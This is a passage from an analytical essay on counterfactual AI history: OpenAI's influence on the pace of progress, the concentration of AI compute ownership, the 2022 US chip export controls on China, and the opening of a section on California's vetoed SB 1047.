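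Somebody would probably have thought of language models as early forms of general intelligence once a chatbot could hold a conversation, although the story also assumes that hardly anyone would have. Science fiction, Alan Turing's test for machine intelligence and a computer's defeat of the world chess champion in 1997 had already made thinking machines a familiar idea.

The story does show that removing the people who worried about AI would not necessarily remove the danger. A smaller change to history is better for estimating what OpenAI changed. Suppose Altman's doubts about catching Google had stopped him from starting OpenAI in 2015, and Sutskever had stayed at Google. DeepMind, the writers who warned about AI, and the graphics chip industry would still have existed.

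### The pace of progress

Without OpenAI, Google would still have had the means to build large language models. Its researchers invented the transformer, and it had far more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI's main contribution was its willingness to spend a large share of its resources on one model before anyone knew that it would be worth the money. OpenAI came to this approach gradually. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI's most credible path was to have AI systems compete against each other, as in its work on the video game Dota 2.

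By 2021, organisations other than OpenAI were training very large models. That December, DeepMind announced one with 280 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns during training), compared with 175 billion for OpenAI's GPT-3. But some of these projects imitated GPT-3, so they are weak evidence that others would have built such models without OpenAI.

Falling costs would have made betting on large language models less risky each year. In 2024 Karpathy trained a model comparable to the largest version of GPT-2 for about $700, while the original cost tens of thousands of dollars in 2019. OpenAI therefore probably brought large language models forward by one to three years. This is a substantial effect, and it supports Musk's view that OpenAI accelerated AI, but not the view that AI would have stalled without OpenAI.

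### The number of rivals

Which companies became leaders depended much more on OpenAI. Anthropic's founders learned to build large language models there, Sutskever left it to found Safe Superintelligence, and Musk started xAI after losing the struggle for control of OpenAI. Without OpenAI, many of these people would have been colleagues at Google or in universities.

Even without OpenAI and Anthropic, more than one company would probably have built advanced language models. Former Google researchers founded Cohere in 2019 and Character.AI in 2021, and Facebook, Microsoft and several Chinese companies had their own research groups. But it was highly contingent that two of the strongest companies would be OpenAI, a former non-profit, and its offshoot, Anthropic.

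If Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI, there would have been one fewer leading laboratory, and OpenAI would have kept much of the expertise it lost.

### Public release

Google had chatbots before ChatGPT. It described Meena in January 2020 and LaMDA in May 2021, but kept both from the general public. It had reasons to wait. A chatbot that invented facts could damage its reputation, and people who asked a chatbot instead of searching might stop clicking on its search advertisements.

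OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. By one estimate it had 100 million users two months later. Google's managers declared a "code red", announced a competing chatbot, Bard, in February 2023 and merged Google Brain with DeepMind that April. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine. The speed of these responses is strong evidence that ChatGPT changed rivals' plans, since Google had had the technology for years without offering it to everyone.

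Whether another company would soon have released a popular chatbot depends on the date of the imagined change. If OpenAI had merely shelved ChatGPT in November 2022, a competitor would probably have released one within a year, because several already had chatbots. Character.AI had opened its chatbot to the public that September, and Anthropic had trained a version of Claude by the summer but was holding it back.

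If OpenAI had not been founded in 2015, Claude would not have existed either, so it could not have taken OpenAI's place. Character.AI is a better candidate, because its founders were Google engineers who had worked on Meena and LaMDA and wanted the public to use such systems. They might have left Google even without OpenAI's example. It seems plausible that a mass-market chatbot would have arrived two or three years later, giving governments and schools that much longer before they had to respond to one. Early investment in the data centres that run these systems would have changed too.

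### Attention to safety

The founders' worries had practical results. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, showed how to train an AI system on people's judgements about which of two behaviours was better. They intended this as safety research, but OpenAI later used the technique to make its models follow instructions. This made AI easier to steer, and it also sped up commercial use by helping to make ChatGPT useful enough to attract millions of people.

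OpenAI's founders also foresaw a race. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. Yet four years later, ChatGPT led OpenAI's competitors to release products faster.

Without these laboratories, philosophers and computer scientists such as Russell would still have warned about advanced AI, but they would have had fewer colleagues inside the companies building it and less access to the most capable models. Google's caution with LaMDA suggests that a large company without OpenAI's mission could still hold back a product, though fear of embarrassment does less for safety than research into how a system might go wrong. Founding the three laboratories very probably increased the amount of safety research, but it probably also reduced the time available to do it. The evidence doesn't show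 which effect was larger.

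## Was the concentration of AI computing power in a few firms bound to happen?

OpenAI had only about 600 graphics chips in 2017. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that by the end of 2025 OpenAI was using computing power equal to about 1.7 million H100s. The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip, is a common unit for comparing AI chips. Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind at about 1.6 million, Anthropic at 1.2 million, Meta's main AI laboratory at 1 million and Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, at 0.6 million.

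OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so the list of owners looks different. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone held about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

The best source for earlier years is *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025), which compiles public data on about 500 large systems.

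| | Early 2019 | March 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share that companies owned | under 40% | about 80% |
| Share in the United States | about 70% | about 75% |
| Share in China | about 20% | about 15% |
| Leading system | Summit, at a US government laboratory | Colossus, built by xAI |
| Cost of its hardware | $200 million | $7 billion |

The data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, and companies publish less than governments do. The shift to private ownership is too large for these gaps to explain, but small changes in a country's measured share may not be real. Newer estimates from customs records, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are similar, with 72 per cent of AI compute since 2022 ending up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China.

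People who call this concentration inevitable could be making any of three claims:

- A few owners would hold most of the compute.
- Those owners would be today's five companies.
- Most of the compute would be in the United States.

### Why there are few owners

Larger training runs tend to produce better models. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's prediction error was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Ten times as much compute cut the error by only about 11 per cent (10^−0.05 ≈ 0.89). That is a poor return if customers pay in proportion to accuracy, but a good one if most choose whichever model is best. The chips in a training run also have to exchange results constantly, so ten groups with a tenth of the chips each can't easily pool them to build the same model.

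Developing a model is expensive, but answering one more question costs little. Suppose development costs $1 billion and serving a customer costs $10 a year. A company with 200 million customers spends $15 on each in the first year, while a rival with 5 million spends $210. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) concludes that such costs create a strong tendency towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can supply the whole market more cheaply than several. So far the result has been a handful of developers, and the largest of Epoch's five uses less than three times as much compute as the smallest. But the cost of entry keeps rising. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* finds that the most expensive training run now costs roughly ten times what it did when GPT-4 appeared in 2023.

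These costs explain the small number of developers better than the small number of owners, since developers can rent chips. Owners have the advantage of several uses for their chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* describes three: renting them to customers, supplying the owner's own AI laboratory, and running products such as search and the systems that choose advertisements. A company with all three can order chips years ahead with less fear that they will sit idle than a start-up, which has no such alternatives if its model fails.

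Manufacturing adds another obstacle. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, and that Nvidia's designs account for over 60 per cent of the world's AI compute. Chip designers also compete for limited supplies of memory and of the advanced packaging that joins memory to processors. Shortages favour buyers who can commit billions of dollars early, but they don't always favour the biggest, because Nvidia has reason to support smaller customers when the biggest are designing their own chips. In 2023 Nvidia invested in CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency miner that now rents out AI chips.

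Together, these causes make the outcome in the first claim look overdetermined, at least from about 2020. Without the cloud companies, laboratories would have had to buy their own chips, and few could have raised the money. If several manufacturers had matched TSMC, chips would have been cheaper, but large companies would have had reason to buy more of them. If bigger training runs had stopped producing worthwhile gains after GPT-4, companies would still have needed enormous data centres to serve hundreds of millions of users. An observer in 2012 would have had less reason to expect this concentration, because the AlexNet team had just set a record with two graphics chips made for video games.

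### Cheaper training and open models

The Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to refute this argument. In December 2024 it reported that the final training run of its V3 model had cost about $5.6 million, far less than comparable American models were thought to cost. The following month Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value in one day, as investors feared that developers would need fewer chips.

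The large companies bought more chips instead. *Hyperscale capex dollar is buying less Nvidia* (Chen, 2026) reports that the five largest cloud operators spent $181.5 billion on property and equipment in the second quarter of 2026, 87 per cent more than a year earlier. Cheaper training lets small companies do more, but large companies can also use the savings to build better models or serve more people for the same money.

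DeepSeek's figure also excluded research done before the final training run. Epoch AI points out that developers use much of their compute on experiments, and that a competitor who learns from the results could match them for a fraction of the cost. As with the companies that copied GPT-3, a follower's low costs are weak evidence that the leaders could have done without large amounts of compute.

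Capable models are much less concentrated than chips. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI found that open-weight models small enough for a personal computer trailed the best models by less than a year. Stanford HAI reports that one open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, does about as well on several benchmarks as xAI's Grok 4, which has nearly 90 times as many parameters. A few benchmarks can't show that two models are equally useful, but a company clearly can't keep a given level of ability to itself for long.

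Having a model still doesn't mean being able to run it on a large scale. Someone with a downloaded model and a home computer can run a copy or two, while a company with a million chips can run enough copies to serve a country or staff a research programme. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 to run models for users. Owning compute matters less each year for getting a good answer from an AI system, but it matters a great deal for putting millions of AI agents to work at once.

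Control over the use of AI compute may also become more concentrated. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five leading developers used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, with OpenAI and Anthropic together using 15 to 20 per cent. If those two began with 20 per cent and their share grew by a third each year, it would reach 40 per cent in about two and a half years. This projection is tentative and assumes that they can keep raising money at the same pace.

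### Nvidia and CUDA

In 2007 Nvidia released CUDA, software that lets programmers use its graphics chips for general calculations. The company supported CUDA on all its new graphics chips for years before many customers wanted it. The AlexNet team used CUDA in 2012, and other researchers built their tools around it. Those tools made Nvidia's chips more attractive to later researchers, through the process of increasing returns that Arthur described.

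The first of two possible backups to CUDA was ATI, another graphics company, which released a similar but more basic tool in 2006. Researchers had also already run neural networks on graphics chips without CUDA. This shows that the idea would have survived, but ATI or its new owner, AMD, might not have supported it for as long as Nvidia did.

The second backup was for large companies to design their own chips, and the evidence for this one is stronger. Google began using its tensor processing units (TPUs) in 2015, and they now supply about three-quarters of its compute. Amazon also has its own chips, and Anthropic uses both companies' designs. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, TPU shipments doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. But Google designed the first TPU after deep learning had succeeded on Nvidia's chips, so without CUDA this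 backup might have arrived several years later.

Nvidia's decision therefore had a large effect on who profits from AI chips and probably some effect on timing. It may even have made ownership of the chips less concentrated. Nvidia sells to anyone with the money, whereas Google long kept its TPUs in its own data centres. If every large company had relied on its own designs, newcomers such as CoreWeave and xAI would have struggled to get chips.

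Nvidia's position is already less secure among its largest customers. Chen calculates that Nvidia received 26.8 cents of every dollar the five cloud operators spent in the second quarter of 2026, down from a peak of 33.2 cents three quarters earlier. Part of the decline may reflect higher spending on land, buildings and power, so it doesn't measure how quickly rival chips are replacing Nvidia's.

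### Microsoft's deal with OpenAI

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it also became OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier. Microsoft then built large computing systems for OpenAI, and OpenAI's ChatGPT later set off the rush to buy chips. Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023.

OpenAI's alternative to Microsoft was another cloud company. OpenAI had used Google's cloud in 2018 to train its system for playing Dota 2, and Microsoft executives feared losing OpenAI to Amazon. Anthropic similarly took money and compute from Amazon and Google. OpenAI has since signed deals with Oracle, CoreWeave, Google and Amazon.

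These later deals are weaker evidence about 2019, when OpenAI had no popular product and an investor might well have offered it less. A smaller deal could have delayed GPT-3 and the boom that followed ChatGPT. But almost every company that could have replaced Microsoft was another giant with a cloud business. The deal affected how much of the world's compute Microsoft would own, and perhaps when the boom began, but not whether a few companies would dominate.

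### Competition policy

US regulators measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share of a market and adding the results. Under their 2023 guidelines, a market with a total above 1,800 is highly concentrated. Google holds about 25 per cent of AI compute, Meta about 10, and Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle together about 36. If those last three have equal shares, the five firms contribute 25² + 10² + 3 × 12² = 1,157. Unequal shares would raise the total, and smaller owners would add a little. Ownership of compute therefore seems only moderately concentrated by this standard. Chip design is much more concentrated, since Nvidia's share of over 60 per cent adds more than 3,600 on its own.

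Regulators intervened in chip design when the US Federal Trade Commission sued in December 2021 to stop Nvidia from buying Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's rivals use. Nvidia gave up two months later. Regulators had fewer opportunities to stop the concentration of ownership, because the big companies mostly got their computing power by building data centres, which merger law doesn't restrict. Britain's competition authority examined Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI for over a year and decided in March 2025 that it did not qualify for a merger investigation. If the authority had blocked the partnership, OpenAI could have rented more computing power from Microsoft's rivals.

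A more drastic intervention nearly happened much earlier, when a US judge ordered Microsoft in June 2000 to split into two companies for abusing its monopoly in operating systems. An appeals court overturned the order a year later, and the Bush administration then stopped seeking a break-up. This was a near miss because only a small change in events was needed, and a judge with the authority to order the split had already done so. A divided Microsoft might never have built a major cloud business or funded OpenAI. But Amazon and Google would have been there to take its place, and with one fewer rival they might have held even more of the world's compute.

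Policy could matter more if the AI boom ends in a crash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, compares AI with the railways and warns that the dominant firms could then absorb failing rivals unless regulators act first. Merger law applies to such purchases.

### Public computers

Governments once owned the largest machines. Pilz and colleagues list Frontier, a $600 million system at a US government laboratory, as the leading AI supercomputer as late as June 2023. Less than two years later, xAI had built Colossus, which cost more than eleven times as much.

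The United States considered a public alternative. In January 2023 a government task force proposed a National AI Research Resource, which would give academics access to compute and data and cost $2.6 billion over six years. The government started a small pilot in 2024, but Congress never funded the full plan. In 2026 the five largest cloud operators were spending $2.6 billion about every 31 hours. The full plan would have helped university researchers, who often can't afford to rent thousands of chips, but it could not have changed who owned most of the world's compute.

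Matching the companies would have required a far larger public programme. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects America's biggest technology companies to spend about $670 billion on compute this year, or 2 per cent of the country's GDP. That is about five times the Manhattan Project's share in its peak year. In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to develop artificial general intelligence, but it wanted the money to go to leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. Other governments have also relied on companies. Projects they supported accounted for about 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025, and Epoch AI finds that companies own most of these projects.

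Private companies were therefore a strong backup for public computing, and often its contractors. Even a successful public programme would have changed the type of owner more than the number of owners, because ownership would still be highly concentrated if a government built most of a country's AI compute.

### Would the owners have been the same?

The second claim is strongest for Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which already had 68 per cent of the world's cloud market in 2019. They had the sites, customers and credit to expand quickly, and it is hard to find a small change after 2019 that would have removed any of them from the list. Nobody could have been so confident in 2005, before Amazon opened its cloud business.

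Meta and Oracle are less secure examples. Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2024 that Meta had lacked enough chips to recommend short videos, so it ordered enough for that purpose and then doubled the order in case it needed them for something else. He was speaking after the extra chips had proved useful, but his account suggests that competition from TikTok gave Meta part of its early advantage in AI. Oracle was not among the three leading cloud companies in 2019 and owes much of its growth to OpenAI. If Microsoft had met all of OpenAI's computing needs, Oracle might not be on the list.

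xAI shows that a newcomer could still join. Musk founded it in 2023, and by March 2025 it had the largest known AI supercomputer, with 200,000 chips. Entry was possible for somebody who could raise billions of dollars, which counts against the second claim and supports the first. Owning so many chips did not secure xAI a lead in AI, either. In 2026 it agreed to rent the whole of its first Colossus data centre to Anthropic, as part of a deal worth up to $15 billion a year.

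### Why the United States?

American companies led in cloud computing and AI research before the boom, and Pilz and colleagues think this is the main reason most AI supercomputers are in the United States. In their data, the country already had a share of about 70 per cent in 2019, three years before it restricted sales of advanced chips to China, so the restrictions can't explain how the lead began, but they may help explain why it lasted. China's share seems to have reached about 40 per cent in early 2022 before it fell, though Pilz and colleagues can't tell whether this was a real trend or a result of missing data.

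The US now has far more of the largest AI data centers than China. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that China had only three of the top 60 in July 2026.

American firms can, however, own data centres outside the United States. Lokshin (2026), in *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough*, compared 85 countries and found that the cost of producing compute differs by only 12 to 20 per cent, because chips are the main expense and cost much the same everywhere. With differences that small, where companies build depends on other factors. Lokshin stresses finance, stable regulation and trust, while the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* finds that getting electricity quickly matters more than cheap energy or tax breaks. American projects have been faster than most, but crowded grids, permits and local opposition are slowing them, and Gulf states are offering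 energy and capital.

The American share would be below half, rather than 72 per cent, only if about three in ten of the chips now in the country were elsewhere. Slower permits in the United States and faster ones in the Gulf could have moved some of them, and unrestricted sales to China could have moved more. An American lead was very likely by 2019, but the size of today's majority depended on where companies chose to build and what the US government allowed them to sell.

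## Were the 2022 US chip export controls avoidable, and did they change the outcome?

On 7 October 2022 the US government stopped companies from sending the most powerful AI chips to China without a licence, which it would normally refuse. Participants have since described the arguments behind the decision, so it is fairly clear which alternatives were open. The effects are harder to judge, because the government has changed the rules repeatedly and nobody can observe what Chinese companies would otherwise have bought.

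### What the rules restricted

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) set out the new rules. The bureau (BIS) is the part of the US Commerce Department that regulates exports. It restricted three things:

- **Chips:** sellers needed a licence to send China any chip above certain performance limits, or a computer containing one.
- **Chipmaking equipment:** sellers needed a licence for some advanced machines, and for any American product they knew was going to a Chinese factory that made advanced chips. For processors, "advanced" meant roughly the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or newer.
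- **Work by "US persons":** American citizens, residents and companies needed a licence to help such factories, even if the equipment involved was entirely foreign.

TSMC makes Nvidia's AI chips in Taiwan, so a ban covering only exports from the United States would have missed them. BIS therefore claimed authority over chips made anywhere with American technology or equipment. Every chip factory uses at least some American equipment, as Lawfare explains, so the rule covered the entire global supply.

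A chip needed a licence only if it reached both of two limits. The first was on its processing score, which is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The second was on how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips, which matters in large training runs.

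| Nvidia chip | Processing score (limit 4,800) | Transfer speed (limit 600 gigabytes a second) | Needed a licence in 2022? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | No |
| H100 | about 15,800 | 900 | Yes |
| H800 | about 15,800 | 400 | No |

Nvidia designed the A800 and H800 for China by slowing their connections to other chips, and sold them legally for about a year. In October 2023 BIS dropped the transfer-speed condition and added a limit on performance relative to chip size. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has a much lower processing score.

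### Earlier restrictions

The first Trump administration had already used export controls against Chinese technology companies. In 2018 it banned the telecoms company ZTE from buying American parts, then lifted the ban within three months. It restricted sales to Huawei in 2019, and in 2020 cut the company off from TSMC by claiming authority over foreign chips made with American technology. That December it restricted sales to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. Under American pressure, the Dutch government had also declined to renew ASML's licence to send China its most advanced lithography machine, which prints the finest patterns on chips.

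Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in Biden's White House, says in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that "the shot was fired" with Trump's actions against ZTE and Huawei. But the 2022 rule had a more ambitious aim and applied to a whole country rather than to particular companies or a particular machine, as the earlier measures had.

Biden's national security adviser explained that aim in a speech on 16 September 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*. He said that the United States had previously tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead, but now needed "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The speech is good evidence of the administration's reasons, but it came too late to have caused the decision. The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) reports that Biden had approved the controls by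 early 2022. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* reports that Nvidia and AMD had already received orders to stop selling their best AI chips to China, and that the orders became public around 1 September.

### Narrower controls, or later ones

WIRED's *Inside the Biden Administration's Gamble to Freeze China's AI Future* describes a breakfast at which Chhabra and his colleague Jason Matheny told Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, that they were planning something big and would need his help. Estevez told WIRED that he and Chhabra "argued all the time" but agreed on the direction. They argued over whether to impose broad restrictions or targeted ones that left companies more flexibility.

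A narrower rule was a real option, since Estevez, who headed the agency responsible for the rule, was among the people arguing over its breadth. There is much less evidence that anybody senior wanted no new controls. Officials looking back may exaggerate how much they agreed, but Estevez had no obvious reason to invent the arguments. For chips, a narrower rule might have made little difference at first, because H800 sales kept the actual rule narrow in practice for its first year.

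Officials also considered waiting for allies. The Wire China reports that talks with Japan and the Netherlands were moving slowly, and that officials wanted to act before Chinese companies could buy the H100, which was about to enter full production. Citing urgency, BIS skipped the usual public comment period for the equipment controls. War on the Rocks' *How to Win Friends and Choke China's Chip Supply* (2023) points out that BIS acted without any other country's support.

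In January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed to restrict more equipment, and their rules were in force by September. If Washington had waited for them, its own controls might have come about a year later, or later still without an American rule already in place to put pressure on the two countries. Chinese factories could have used that year to buy more American machines. Chinese AI companies would have gained less, because they could buy H800s that year even with the controls.

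The controls came less than two months before ChatGPT's release, when few people outside the leading laboratories believed that more compute would keep producing better models, as a guest and host discuss in the Council on Foreign Relations' *U.S.-China AI Race Escalates + Chip Bans Aren't Working*. If the controls had come long after ChatGPT, the case for restricting AI chips would have been easier to make, but Nvidia would have had far more sales to defend.

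### Would another administration have done the same?

A change of about 43,000 votes in three states would have tied the Electoral College in 2020 and sent the decision to the House of Representatives, which would probably have chosen Trump. His record suggests that a second term starting in 2021 would have brought further restrictions on Chinese companies. It is much less clear whether he would have restricted AI chip sales to all of China. He dropped the penalty on ZTE after an appeal from China's president, Xi Jinping, and after returning to office he allowed sales of chips that Biden's rules had blocked.

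The beliefs of Biden's officials also seem to have mattered. BIS justified the rule by citing weapons design, military planning and surveillance. *Why Trump Flip-Flopped on Nvidia Selling H20 Chips to China* reports that several key officials also thought AI could soon bring major military and economic advantages, and that some thought artificial general intelligence might be close. Few politicians held that view in 2022. Tighter controls on Chinese chipmaking were therefore likely under either president, but a nationwide limit on AI chips that autumn depended heavily on who was advising Biden.

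### How much compute did China lose?

The fairest comparison is with a world where the Dutch limits and the measures against Huawei and SMIC remain, but Nvidia can sell its best chips to other Chinese customers. Nvidia said in late 2023 that products newly requiring licences for China and a few other countries had recently made up 20 to 25 per cent of its data-centre sales. The first year of controls therefore reduced the quality of the chips China could buy more than the quantity.

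The later rules had a larger effect. According to the figures on compute ownership, only about 10 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in China. If China had kept a 20 per cent share of the same total, it would have received twice as much. This estimate is rough because it assumes that Chinese companies would have matched the enormous growth in American spending after ChatGPT. They might have spent less, in which case the rules reduced China's compute by a smaller amount.

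Stockpiling weakened the effect of the export controls. In 2023 Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and Tencent reportedly ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips while they still could. Chinese factories also bought so much equipment before tighter rules took effect that China accounted for nearly half of ASML's machine sales in some quarters of 2023 and 2024.

Estimates of smuggling vary widely. In a study for the think tank CNAS, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. That is about a million chips if each uses 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling. The two figures may cover different periods, and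 neither is reliable enough to correct the 10 per cent estimate with confidence.

Chinese companies also rented restricted chips in other countries. Counting only the chips inside China therefore overstates how much usable compute they lost, at least for the period before Washington restricted such rentals in November 2026.

### The quality of Chinese models

Graylin argues in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that restricting compute hasn't preserved the American lead. He puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at two to three months, down from 12 to 14, even though the controls became stricter over the same period. Epoch AI measured an average gap of about seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, so the exact trend depends on how one compares the models.

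A shrinking gap doesn't show that the controls had no effect, because it might have shrunk further without them. Suppose the compute that leading developers use for training quadruples each year. If the controls halved a developer's compute, it would be six months behind where it would otherwise have been, since 4^0.5 = 2. The true delay could easily be shorter. A national shortage need not reduce every training run equally, because a government or company can concentrate its chips on one important model, and a follower can also learn from what the leaders publish.

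DeepSeek is the most disputed example. It built R1, the model that alarmed investors in January 2025, on V3, an inexpensive model it had trained on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia sold those chips legally under the original rule, so V3's success is evidence of a gap in that rule, and weaker evidence about how controls without the gap would have worked. The limit on transfer speed did create extra work, because DeepSeek's engineers had to write special code to get around the H800's slow connections.

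Training is expensive everywhere, so DeepSeek would have had good reason to save compute even without the restrictions that Graylin says encouraged its innovations in efficiency. With the same methods and more chips, it could probably have trained a better model. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, told a Chinese news outlet in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He said this months before R1 made the company famous, so he had little reason to flatter American policy.

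Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in January 2025 that DeepSeek's V3 model was roughly in line with the expected fall in training costs, and that controls still mattered because companies would spend the savings on better models. In May 2025, Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, called the controls a failure because they had helped Chinese chipmakers. Both had commercial interests, since Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and Nvidia wanted to sell to China. They were also judging different outcomes, because controls can make Chinese models worse than they would have been and still strengthen Nvidia's Chinese rivals.

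### China's own chips

The Chinese government was trying to replace foreign chips long before 2022. It set up a national investment fund for the industry in 2014 and announced its "Made in China 2025" plan a year later. Huawei launched its Ascend 910 AI chip in 2019. In July 2022, three months before the controls, analysts found that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips without ASML's most advanced machines. China would therefore have pursued its own AI chips even without the October rule, especially after the US restricted sales to ZTE and Huawei.

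The controls forced Chinese AI companies to consider Huawei's chips, though they had preferred Nvidia's and the software that ran on them. Huang said in 2025 that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95 to 50 per cent in four years. Li (2026) reports in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* that Chinese designs had more than half of the market by 2026, though Nvidia's chips still led in training the most advanced models.

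Market share can be a misleading measure of self-sufficiency. Suppose a country buys ten foreign chips and makes two. If controls cut the foreign chips to two and domestic production rises to three, the domestic share rises from 17 to 60 per cent, but the country has five chips instead of twelve.

The controls also made Chinese chips harder to produce. Graylin, though a critic of the controls, accepts that restrictions on equipment limited Huawei and SMIC in the near term, and places Chinese alternatives one or two generations behind the best Western chips. Huawei plans to sell its next AI chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027. In *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), The Straits Times describes Huawei's technology as still trailing Nvidia's. Huawei also relied on foreign factories for some of its progress. Gregory Allen of CSIS reported in 2025 that TSMC had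 made more than two million pieces of silicon for Huawei's AI chips, through orders that other companies placed on Huawei's behalf.

The 2022 rule probably gave Chinese chip designers more customers sooner, while slowing the factories that had to make their chips. The evidence doesn't settle which effect will be larger by 2030.

### Tightening and loosening

| Date | Change | Direction |
|---|---|---|
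| October 2023 | BIS restricts the A800 and H800 | Tighter |
| December 2024 | BIS restricts the fast memory that AI chips need | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Biden's AI Diffusion Rule sets licensing terms for the whole world | Tighter, but Trump's administration abandons it in May |
| April 2025 | The Trump administration restricts the H20 | Tighter |
| July 2025 | It agrees to allow H20 sales again | Looser |
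| January 2026 | BIS considers licences for the more powerful H200 case by case | Looser |
| November 2026 | BIS restricts remote access and sales to five more countries | Tighter |

ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that Trump had announced the H200 change in December 2025, with a quarter of the proceeds going to the US government. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remained off limits.

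The latest rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers need a licence if they know that a data centre anywhere will provide Chinese companies with computing power above a total processing score of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many American-owned customers there, and formally cancels most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

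These reversals show that the limits on AI chips were never locked in. They still depend on who wins arguments inside the government. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports divisions within the administration over chip sales, and the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) explicitly states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment have been more durable.

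China's response has been harder to reverse. In July 2026, a US official told Congress that very few H200s had been shipped to China or Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Sales should have surged after the H200 decision if American rules had been the only obstacle. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that Beijing let in the first deliveries in August but required companies to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland.

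Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter to late October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). It also reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for Beijing's approval. That number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, since $2.4 billion would buy only about 80,000 chips at $30,000 each. But several large Chinese companies had received only about 10,000 each, despite strong demand.

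By 2026, Beijing's import limits had become a backup cause that could keep most of Nvidia's chips out even when Washington allowed their sale. The 2022 controls may have led to those limits, since a government that has lost access to a supplier has reason to avoid depending on it again. But China had already learned that lesson when Huawei lost access to TSMC in 2020, so the October 2022 rule can't be their only cause.

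## Did the veto of California's SB 1047 change how AI is regulated?

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, so the strictest rules for the companies that build it come from the states. In August 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, written by State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. The vote was 48 to 16 in the Assembly and 30 to 9 in the Senate. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, and exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a weaker bill that Wiener also wrote.

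### What the bill would have required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered AI models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations and $100 million of compute to train, along with expensive modified versions of them. Their developers would have had to:

- write a safety plan before training, publish it with trade secrets removed, and show the state attorney general the full version on request
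- be able to shut down promptly any training run, and every copy of the model they controlled
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure that did $500 million of damage
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules. If a violation injured someone, damaged property or threatened public safety, the penalty could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the compute used to train the model, and 30 per cent for a repeat violation. For a model trained with $1 billion of compute, the maximum penalties would be $100 million and $300 million.

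### The governor's reasons

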